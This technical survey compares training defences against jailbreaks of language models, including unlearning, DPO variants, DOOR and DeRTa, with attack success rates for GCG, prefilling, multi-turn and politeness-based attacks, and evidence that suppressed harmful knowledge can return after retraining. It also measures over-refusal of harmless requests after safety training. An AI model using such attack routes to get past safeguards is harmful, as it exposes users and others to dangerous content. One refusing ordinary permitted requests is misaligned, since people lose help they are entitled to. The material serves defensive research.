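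The plots suggest that the tight clustering of harmful answers causes the ripple effect, but they don't establish it. The harmless answers were given to harmless questions, so the two groups differ in topic as well as in harmfulness. Such projections can also exaggerate the separation between clusters. A stronger test would vary how tightly harmful answers cluster and measure whether the ripple effect also changes.

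The other explanation is that harmful answers share wording. An answer about buying a handgun illegally and one about getting a bomb through an airport may both recommend false identity papers. They may also share openings such as "Here's a plan", which aren't harmful in themselves. For a harmful question absent from training, training lowered the probability that the answer would start with "Here" from 0.23 to about 2 in 100 billion. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. The model had evidently learned to avoid the word only after certain kinds of question.

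Wording shared with the training answers can't fully explain why other harmful answers become less likely. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004, and Zhang and colleagues class this as an expression the model had not seen in training. They also found that specific steps absent from the training answers became unlikely.

The ripple effect is weaker for three kinds of harm:

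- **Dispersed knowledge.** Two sampled answers about making a pipe bomb had much in common, while two articles denying the scale of a genocide used different arguments. Suppressing one such article does little to the next.
- **Implicit harms.** A request to sort people's profiles by nationality can produce a biased answer without using any dangerous knowledge.
- **Policy-dependent cases.** Building a chemical sprayer may be gardening or preparation for an attack, depending on who is asking.

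Zhang and colleagues identified the last two by running GCG on 240 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 16 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. HarmBench's standalone requests are mostly for definite instructions, so the main results probably overstate the method's effectiveness.

Adding more harmful examples doesn't guarantee a ripple effect either. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples while training four small models on medical questions. The models gave no harmful answers to plain harmful questions, but jailbreak versions of the questions still succeeded 21% to 42% of the time. Safe Unlearning, trained on 100 harmful questions, did much better against human-written jailbreaks. The difference may come from its toward loss, which the gradient-ascent runs lacked, or from the extensive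 medical training, which weakened refusals when used alone.

Sasaki and colleagues propose listing what the model should keep instead of what it should forget. Their method trains the model towards random guessing on text it generates, while ordinary training preserves its abilities in one domain, such as medicine. A separate check returns a fixed refusal whenever the model's predictions are close to random. With medicine as the domain, jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. The method suits a medical assistant but not a general chatbot, since it also removes harmless abilities outside the chosen domain.

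### The conflict with CAPO

When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO's loss but without the embedding attacks, it gave almost no protection against GCG. Two differences from Safe Unlearning may explain this, but no experiment has isolated either.

The first is the length of the penalised text. CAPO's harmful targets resemble the short, compliant openings that GCG targets. Penalising these openings has little effect on the rest of the answer, which the model can still write once GCG restores the opening.

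The second is the strength of the penalty. CAPO trains towards a fixed gap between the refusal and the harmful answer. With β = 0.25, raising the refusal's probability from 5% to 37% would reach it, even if the harmful answer became no less likely. An attack during training makes this target harder to reach. Safe Unlearning reduced the probability of harmful answers much further. On Mistral, it raised perplexity on unseen harmful answers from 1.8 to 763,000, making the typical token about 400,000 times less likely.

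Other results suggest that both the strength of the penalty and the length of the penalised answers matter. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of DPO on the same complete answers, and the stronger one cut GCG's success rate on Llama to 2%, compared with 34% for the weaker one. But length seems to matter even when the penalty is mild. Eraser stops at a perplexity of about 7, and without its random text it still reduced AIM's success rate from 19.6% to 3.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues also penalised complete answers without an attack, and GCG's success rate fell by four-fifths. NPO without attacks achieved almost nothing in the CAPO experiments, even though it has no target gap at which to stop, so short targets are the likelier explanation.

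The models, training settings and baselines differed too. Settling the question would require training four versions of one model, each on either short or complete answers with either a weak or a strong penalty, and running the same attacks on all four.

### Newer designs: SafeLLM and JPU

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, edit the model's weights directly instead of training with a penalty. When the model gives a harmful answer, their method finds the token that contributes most to the harm and the feed-forward layers that do most to produce it. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. The method then calculates a change Δ to a layer's output weights W by solving

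minimise ‖(W + Δ)K_h − V‖² subject to ‖ΔK_c‖ ≤ θ‖K_c‖

K_h contains the internal inputs that lead to the harmful token, and V contains the outputs those inputs should produce instead. K_c contains inputs from harmless text, so θ limits how much the edit can disturb ordinary answers.

The table gives the success rates of jailbreaks in percent, on harmful questions from two sources.

| Model | Question source | Original | Eraser | Safe Unlearning | SafeLLM |
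|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | StrongREJECT | 79.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | GPTFuzzer | 72.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | StrongREJECT | 84.1 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GPTFuzzer | 78.3 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-J 6B | StrongREJECT | 90.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPTFuzzer | 76.2 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

SafeLLM is at most slightly better than Safe Unlearning here, and it is slightly worse on Llama 2 with StrongREJECT questions. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the forgetting as irreversible, but they tested it only with prompts and didn't try to retrain the edited models.

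*JPU* (Jailbreak Path Unlearning; Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) returns to training on jailbreaks. The method keeps a pool of jailbreak prompts, selects those that the current model is unlikely to refuse, and creates variants of them. It then traces which internal connections push the model towards starting its answer with "Sure". Training adjusts a small share of those connections so that the model gives a fixed refusal and its activations move closer to those of safe replies. A retain loss preserves ordinary answers. Although its name includes "unlearning", JPU has no away loss. Its changing pool of prompts makes it closer to R2D2 than to Safe Unlearning.

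The next table compares attack success rates in percent. MIX-JAIL is a set of about 70,000 jailbreak prompts that Wang and colleagues built from six attack methods.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B: GCG | Llama 2 7B: MIX-JAIL | Llama 3 8B: GCG | Llama 3 8B: MIX-JAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 16.4 |
| Eraser | 4.6 | 14.8 | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4 | 13.5 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
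| Circuit Breaker | 4.8 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| JPU | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 12.2 |

JPU had the lowest rates, but it had an advantage on MIX-JAIL because its training pool and the test set use most of the same attack methods, applied to questions from the same collection of 50. Safe Unlearning had no such advantage, so its result is more informative. On Llama 3, it cut GCG's success rate by almost two-thirds but made hardly any difference on MIX-JAIL. These gains are much smaller than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, partly because the undefended models were already much more resistant to GCG. Even so, training on plain questions may protect less against newer jailbreaks than the original results suggest.

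### Removed or only suppressed?

Training may make a model unlikely to give harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. A new prompt or a little retraining might then be enough to elicit those answers, whereas no jailbreak could recover knowledge that had been removed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that lowering the probability of direct answers can look like forgetting while leaving the knowledge open to indirect attacks.

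Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They trained Llama 3 8B to forget a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so the retraining can't teach the model the missing answers. If accuracy on the remaining facts recovers, the information must still have been in the weights.

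Deeb and Roger found that accuracy recovered to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU and training on wrong answers, in versions that largely preserved the model's other knowledge. They also found signs that facts learned in recent fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from the original training. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach the model invented facts, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

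Retraining on other subjects can also restore unlearned knowledge. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), ordinary instruction training restored a model's memory of news articles that it had supposedly unlearned, although the new data was unlikely to contain them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering unlearned knowledge without changing the weights, by emphasising key words in the question.

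The JPU paper reports a possible reason why jailbreaks still work after unlearning. In a model trained with Eraser, successful jailbreaks and plain harmful questions used largely different parameters in the middle layers and converged only in later layers. Training on plain questions may therefore block one route to the harmful knowledge without blocking others.

None of these retraining tests used Safe Unlearning, but its own results suggest suppression. Mistral's vocabulary has about 33,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a perplexity of about 33,000. After Safe Unlearning, the model's perplexity on unseen harmful answers was 763,000, 23 times higher. A model that had only lost some facts would still predict grammar and common words, so its perplexity would be far below 33,000. To do so much worse than chance, the model must be confidently predicting something else, such as a refusal.

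The ripple effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that training removes harmful knowledge, because a hundred answers on other subjects contain little information about which weights store the steps for making a particular weapon. Training could more easily teach the model to recognise harmful answers in general and avoid them. That would explain why the effect spreads so widely and why the model still answers harmless questions on related subjects.

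The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly concludes that most gradient-based methods reliably suppress behaviour, but that nobody can yet certify true removal. If suppression withstands new jailbreaks, it may be enough for a commercial model that users can reach only through prompts. It protects an open model much less, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

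## Preference losses and the separate refusal term

The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss rewards the preferred answer and penalises the rejected one in a single expression, so the loss can fall even while refusals become less likely. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into a refusal term and a penalty. In its tests, teaching the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer gave most of the protection against prefilling, and the penalty added a smaller gain, mainly against GCG.

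### The penalty inside DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. For safety training, the preferred answer y_s is usually a refusal and the rejected answer y_h is harmful. Let r_s and r_h be each answer's probability divided by its probability under a frozen reference model. DPO gives each answer the score β log r, and it models the chance that a person prefers the refusal as the logistic function σ of the difference between the scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of that chance:

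L_DPO = −log σ(β log r_s − β log r_h) = log(1 + (r_h / r_s)^β)

With r_s fixed at 1, this is the NPO loss apart from a constant factor. A training step moves the weights in the direction

−∇L_DPO = βw [∇log P(y_s | x) − ∇log P(y_h | x)], where w = r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

The first gradient makes the refusal more likely. The second is gradient ascent on the loss for the harmful answer, scaled by a weight w that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely relative to the refusal.

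This weight seems to prevent a collapse. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising log P for preferred answers and lowering it for rejected ones without the weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote "when" over and over. They call this baseline unlikelihood, but this report calls its penalty gradient ascent.

### How both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio r_h / r_s, so it falls whenever the harmful answer loses a larger share of its probability than the refusal does, even if both become less likely. The table compares two possible training results, with β = 1. The last column gives the ordinary toward loss, −log P(refusal).

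| | Refusal | Rejected harmful answer | All other replies | DPO loss | Toward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Both become less likely | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| Refusal becomes more likely | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The DPO loss is lowest for the middle row, even though the model refuses half as often as before and the other replies, which may include harmful ones, have doubled in probability. The toward loss is highest for that row.

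If every reply had its own independent logit, training could not reach the middle row, because each DPO step would raise only the refusal's logit. In a real network, replies share weights, so a step that separates two similar answers can move both in the same direction.

For example, suppose a single internal number h controls how strongly the model's answer agrees with a statement. Raising h by 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises h, because a higher h widens the gap between their logits. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", raising h by 2 changes them to 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. "No" is now about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the most likely answer has changed from "No" to "Yes".

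Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models. They call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of preferred answers falls along with the preference loss. In their simplest experiment, they trained models with DPO on one prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and those of "No" and "Never" rose.

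Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained the most probability were variants such as "yes".

### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more often. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests that a model should refuse, and sampled two answers to each prompt from each model. A grader labelled which answers were refusals, and these counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

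DPO on these pairs lowered refusal rates, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell similarly on test prompts. The training data included nothing to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

The likely cause is the choice of pairs. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Much of the DPO training therefore penalised one refusal relative to another, as in the "No" and "Never" example. Pairs of two compliant answers were also a problem, since training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers still reduced refusals.

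To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. On a general preference dataset, groups of examples with higher scores showed more displacement in every model tested. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

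Three changes prevented the drop in refusals. The first added a supervised loss on the preferred answers, which trains the model toward refusing when those answers are refusals. The second used answers from many different models, labelled by people. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which raised the refusal rate more than the supervised loss did.

Most jailbreak defences pair a refusal with a clearly harmful answer, so they should be much less prone to this failure than the training in Razin and colleagues' experiment. They may still be somewhat prone to it, since Zhao and colleagues found that DPO made refusals after the start of a harmful answer less likely than they were in the original model.

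### DOOR: a refusal loss plus a penalty

Zhao and colleagues call their method Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR). Its loss is

L_DOOR = −log P(y_s | x, start of y_h) + (2/β) log(1 + r_h^β)

The first term is a toward loss computed after a partial harmful answer. In an invented example, the model is given a request for a way into a neighbour's house, followed by "First, check which windows", and learns to continue with a refusal. The length of the partial answer varies at random, so the model learns to refuse at different points. Qi and colleagues had already proposed this kind of training to remedy shallow refusals. The second term is the NPO penalty on the harmful answer.

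The full objective gives L_DOOR a weight of 0.2 and a retain loss on ordinary instructions a weight of 0.8. Zhao and colleagues trained on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. They generated the harmful answers with a copy of the model fine-tuned on 110 harmful examples and the refusals with the original model, then checked both by hand.

### The gradient argument

Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO stops teaching refusal too early. The weight w multiplies both parts of DPO's gradient, so once the harmful answer has become unlikely, the part that makes refusal more likely has also shrunk almost to zero. With β = 0.5, the value they used, w falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 when the harmful answer becomes 10,000 times less likely, even if the refusal has become no more likely. For a 100-token answer, this happens when the probability of each token falls by an average of only 9%.

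In DOOR, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability always has a multiple of 1:

−∇L_DOOR = ∇log P(y_s) − m ∇log P(y_h), where m = 2r_h^β / (1 + r_h^β)

This simplified account leaves out the partial harmful answer. The penalty fades as the harmful answer becomes unlikely, while the push on the refusal's logit shrinks only as the refusal becomes likely.

The strength of this argument depends on β. With β = 0.1, w would reach 0.01 only after the average token had lost about 37% of its probability. This fits Zhang and colleagues' comparison of defences, in which DPO with a small β resisted jailbreaks far better than DPO with a large β. DOOR's advantage over DPO at β = 0.5 may therefore not hold at other settings.

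A further part of the argument concerns unfamiliar attacks. Writing s(y) for the logit of reply y, the direction of a DOOR step becomes

∇s(y_s) − m ∇s(y_h) − (1 − m) Σ_y P(y) ∇s(y)

The last term lowers the logit of every reply in proportion to its probability. DPO has no such term, because the contributions from its two answers cancel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this general pressure helps make refusals more likely than other replies, even replies absent from training. But the term comes from the toward loss, and the penalty weakens it. It is strongest when m = 0, as in refusal training without a penalty. The argument therefore supports separating the refusal term from the penalty, but doesn't justify including the penalty at all.

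### W-DOOR: weighting the tokens of a refusal

A refusal contains many tokens that do little to stop a harmful answer. The weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the toward loss on each refusal token by

a = (P* / P_ref)^(1/τ)

where P* is the probability that a DPO-trained model gives the token and P_ref is the reference model's. Zhao and colleagues set τ to 5, which keeps the weights moderate. A token that DPO has made 100 times more likely gets a weight of about 2.5, and a token it has left unchanged gets 1. After a partial harmful answer, words such as "cannot" tend to get high weights, though the weights are noisy.

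The published formula for W-DOOR also changes the penalty. DOOR applies NPO to the probability of the whole harmful answer, while W-DOOR applies it to each token separately. With β = 0.5, DOOR's penalty falls to half strength once the whole answer is nine times less likely. For a 100-token answer, this takes an average drop of only about 2% in each token's probability. In W-DOOR, the penalty on a token falls to half strength only when that token is nine times less likely.

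If the code follows the formulas, W-DOOR has a much more persistent penalty than DOOR, as well as a weighted refusal loss. Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR suppressed the later parts of harmful answers better than DOOR did, and they credit the token weights. The more persistent penalty could also explain the improvement.

### What the penalty adds

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B in percent. "Refusal training" is DOOR without the penalty.

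| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |

Comparing DOOR with refusal training best measures what the penalty adds. DOOR lowers the success rate of prefilling attacks by 49.2 percentage points, but refusal training accounts for 47.6 of those, so the penalty contributes very little. The penalty helps more against GCG, lowering the success rate by a further 5 points, or about 20 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. On Gemma 2 2B, it also lowers GCG's success rate by 5 points, from 15.6% to 10.6%, and barely changes the rate for prefilling.

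These GCG and AutoDAN results probably make all the defences look stronger than they are, because Zhao and colleagues generated the attacks against the original model and reused them on each trained model. An attacker with the trained model's weights could run a new search, and it is unknown how much the penalty would help then.

None of the methods did much against multi-turn attacks on Llama, where the gap between refusal training and DOOR was two conversations out of 94. On Gemma, attacks succeeded slightly more often after DOOR than after refusal training (52.5% against 50.5%), although W-DOOR reduced the rate to 34.7%. The test is also unusual because the original model writes the earlier replies in each conversation and the trained model writes only the last, so it has no chance to refuse earlier. Zhao and colleagues selected conversations that had ended in a harmful answer, yet the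 original model gave one only about half the time when retested, so sampling or grading has a large effect on these rates.

Zhao and colleagues' own table gives reason to doubt their conclusion that resistance to prefilling is a reliable guide to overall robustness. Prefilling worked three times as often against DPO as against refusal training, but GCG worked about equally often against both. Against a released Circuit Breaker model, prefilling succeeded 33.8% of the time, multi-turn attacks 21.3% and GCG only 4.5%.

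A later test by another group found a smaller benefit from W-DOOR. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B with the published settings and tried ten ways of rewriting harmful requests, including role play and appeals to authority. The average attack success rate fell only from 41.6% to 35.4%. These rewrites do not begin the model's answer with harmful text, so training it to refuse after a partial harmful answer may be of limited use against them.

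Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's own method reduced the rate to 13.2% with an ordinary DPO loss. During training, it gradually switches off the neurons that the model's refusals most depend on, so that other parts of the network learn to refuse, and then switches those neurons back on. Because this is the inventors' own test, it favours their method, but it shows that a joint preference loss can work well if something else in the training makes refusal harder to learn superficially.

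### Refusing mid-answer without a penalty

Decoupled Refusal Training, or DeRTa, has no away loss at all. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, developed it after finding that 478 of 480 refusals by Llama 3 8B Instruct began within the first five tokens. For a harmful request x, a refusal y_s and a harmful answer y_h of T tokens, the loss on harmful requests is

L = −log P(y_s | x, start of y_h) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, first t − 1 tokens of y_h)

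The first term is the same kind of refusal training as in DOOR. The second term trains the model to say "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives it 200 chances to learn to stop. The harmful text is only context, so the model does not learn to write it.

Yuan and colleagues tested the two terms separately on Llama 3 70B. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by people. CodeAttack hides the request in a program for the model to complete, and CompletingAttack removes the chat formatting so that the model continues the text.

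| Training | CodeAttack | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | CompletingAttack | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 95.0 | 74.0 |
| Refusal after a partial answer | 88.0 | 78.0 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 36.0 |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0 | 36.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Both | 21.5 | 24.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Training the model to refuse after a partial answer helped against CompletingAttack but not against CodeAttack or PAIR, while training it to refuse at every position helped against all three. To check whether the model had only learned to produce the word "sorry", Yuan and colleagues prefilled its response with an apology followed by an offer to answer anyway. The model still refused every request.

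Because of the softmax, DeRTa suppresses harmful text throughout the answer without needing an explicit away loss. Suppose the next harmful token has a probability of 0.9. A unit step that raises the probability of "sorry" lowers the harmful token's logit by 0.9, exactly as much as a unit step of per-token unlikelihood. But DeRTa moves the lost probability to "sorry", while unlikelihood can move it to a harmful paraphrase.

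DeRTa also did much better than DPO on Llama 3 8B. Five attacks had an average success rate of 9.6% against DeRTa, compared with 51.2% against DPO trained on the same harmful requests. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because most of DPO's training pairs, about 60,000, compared better and worse answers to harmless requests. DPO training also ran for only one epoch, at a low learning rate.

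The drawback is that DeRTa made the 70-billion-parameter model refuse 64.0% of the XSTest prompts used, up from 18.8% with ordinary refusal training. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced refusals to 18.0% on the remaining prompts, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%.

### Whether a penalty is needed

DeRTa and DOOR suggest that a model can resist prefilling without an explicit penalty if it is trained to refuse after harmful text has begun. Safe Unlearning is consistent with this. Its penalty made a large difference to prefilling, but the comparison model had only learned to refuse at the start of an answer. A penalty on complete answers and refusal training at later positions both change the same later tokens, so a model that has one gains less from the other.

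The evidence for a penalty is stronger for GCG, where DOOR's penalty improved on refusal training by a similar amount in two models. However, Zhao and colleagues' refusal training used only one stopping point per example. The penalty might have added less if the model had learned to say "sorry" at every position. Testing this would require training the same model on DeRTa's loss with and without an NPO term, then running new GCG and PAIR attacks against each version.

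Other researchers have dropped harmful answers from the training data. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on refusals and harmless answers while disabling the model's existing refusal mechanism, so that the model has to learn another. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train the model to answer a request surrounded by a jailbreak with the same answer it gave to the plain request. This made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks.

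Irpan and colleagues describe DPO as a variant of their method that also pushes the model away from its current bad answer. They compared the two on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. DPO was extremely effective on their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it did worst of the methods tested. Sycophancy is a different problem from jailbreaks, but the result is a reason to be careful about applying findings on penalties in small models to large ones.

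## Refusing harmless requests

Training against jailbreaks often makes a model refuse harmless requests, especially ones that resemble the harmful requests in its training data. Defended models have refused anywhere from almost none to nearly all harmless requests, depending on the training and the test. Even when two models resist jailbreaks about equally well, one may refuse several times as many harmless requests as the other. The penalty on harmful answers and the loss that teaches refusal can both contribute, and no published experiment fully separates their effects.

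### How over-refusal arises

Most of these defences train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model can reduce its loss by learning what makes those requests harmful, or by learning anything else they have in common, such as opening with "Give me detailed instructions". Either way, it would refuse every harmful request in the training data. Only the retain loss can teach the model the difference, and only if the harmless data includes requests that share those other features.

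A fixed refusal, like the one Mazeika and colleagues used in R2D2, makes it easier for a model to learn to refuse every request, because it can learn to produce a single sentence without working out what the request asks for. If it gave that reply to everything, its toward loss would be close to zero and its away loss would be low, so only the retain loss would penalise it. Xhonneux and colleagues report that Mazeika and colleagues found the retain loss necessary to prevent this.

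### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the harmless activity of creating a video, and training pairs both with a refusal. They call these elements refusal triggers. Their training uses a refusal loss and a retain loss but no away loss, so the results show what refusal training can do without penalising harmful responses.

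GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version at three levels, each less similar to the original than the last. The table shows the percentage of these requests that an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused.

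| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Same content in new words | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The model refused almost everything when trained without harmless data. After training that included harmless data, it refused less often as the requests became less like the training examples. Changing only the wording made hardly any difference, so the model was responding to the content of the requests as well as to particular phrases.

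Xue and colleagues also compared the internal activations of a trained Llama 2 model on ordinary questions. The questions it refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the questions it answered. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because refusal training may itself make the activations of refused requests more alike.

To fix this, they use the harmless versions as retain data, each paired with a helpful answer. They made 248 of these pairs and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In the table, the first four columns of figures show the percentage of harmless requests the model refused, and the last shows the percentage of harmful requests it did not refuse. JailbreakBench's harmless set mirrors its harmful one, and OR-Bench's hard set contains prompts that even strong models tend to refuse wrongly.

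| Model and retain data | Koala (ordinary questions) | JailbreakBench (harmless set) | GSM8K (school maths) | OR-Bench (hard set) | HEx-PHI (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B, uncensored** | | | | | |
| Before training | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning, Alpaca | 57.2 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, trigger data | 21.1 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 6.7 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.3 |
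| Reinforcement learning, trigger data | 4.4 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 9.7 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, uncensored** | | | | | |
| Before training | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 87.9 |
| Fine-tuning, Alpaca | 43.3 | 90.0 | 30.4 | 99.6 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuning, trigger data | 15.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 3.6 |

Over-refusal was much lower with the trigger data than with Alpaca, even though the trigger data had about a ninetieth as many examples. Across four training set-ups and five harmless benchmarks, the refusal rate ended below its level before training in only two of 20 comparisons, although Xue and colleagues say that the trigger data brought refusals below that level.

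Closely matching the harmless data to the harmful data seems essential. When Xue and colleagues built the retain data from the versions with one element dropped, Llama 3's refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with Alpaca. On another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

The maths results suggest why harmless training examples should closely resemble the harmful ones. School maths problems have little in common with harmful requests, yet Llama 3 refused 95.8% of them after fine-tuning with Alpaca as the harmless examples. If the two sets differ in style, the model can use style to tell them apart and refuse anything that doesn't look like Alpaca. If they are closely matched, it has to distinguish them by whether the request is harmful.

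Most of these tests used plain harmful requests and detected refusals by matching phrases, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks. The exception is a test of a version of Llama 2 7B Chat trained to refuse after a short compliant opening. Prefilling attacks on HEx-PHI succeeded 62.4% of the time before this training. Afterwards, they succeeded 3.3% of the time with Alpaca data and 5.8% with the trigger data.

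### R2D2 and polite requests

R2D2 tends to refuse commands but answer polite questions, whether the request is harmless or harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and that it explained how to build a bomb only when asked politely.

One test of R2D2 used 40 harmless requests written in HarmBench's style, such as describing the history of a coastal town, explaining how to bake a chocolate cake and writing a persuasive article about recycling. The replies were checked by hand. R2D2 answered 17 of the requests and refused 23. Zephyr 7B, which is built on the same base model, answered all 40.

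The evidence about harmful requests is weaker. Xhonneux and colleagues measured how often polite versions of these requests succeeded against R2D2, but they give no rate for the original wording. The bomb example shows that politeness can get past R2D2's refusals, but not how often it does.

Refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones probably have the same cause. A model that associates commands with refusals will refuse too many harmless commands and too few harmful questions. Over-refusal can therefore be a sign that part of a model's apparent robustness depends on how the test's requests are worded.

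Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same 40 requests on models trained with their own methods, CAT and CAPO. They also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions.

| Model | Added training | Harmless commands answered (%) | MMLU questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 100 | 5 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 100 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 97.5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65 | 20 |
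| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 100 | 20 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 100 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 99 | 217 |
| R2D2 | – | 42.5 | 308 |

The 99% figure for Zephyr with CAT must contain a small error, because no whole number of requests out of 40 gives it. The same model refused 217 exam questions, or 3.8%, so a nearly perfect result on 40 short commands doesn't rule out over-refusal elsewhere. CAT made Phi-3-Mini refuse 14 of the 40 commands. CAPO made it refuse only four, even though CAPO trains on no harmless data.

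### Why the usual benchmarks missed it

Refusals that a model learned in conversations may not appear in standard versions of MMLU and of ARC, a set of school science questions. These versions leave out the chat template, the set of markers that chat products add to every message to separate it from the model's reply. Without the template, the model treats the question as ordinary text to continue. ARC is even less likely to show refusals because it only compares the probabilities of the listed answers, and the model never writes a reply.

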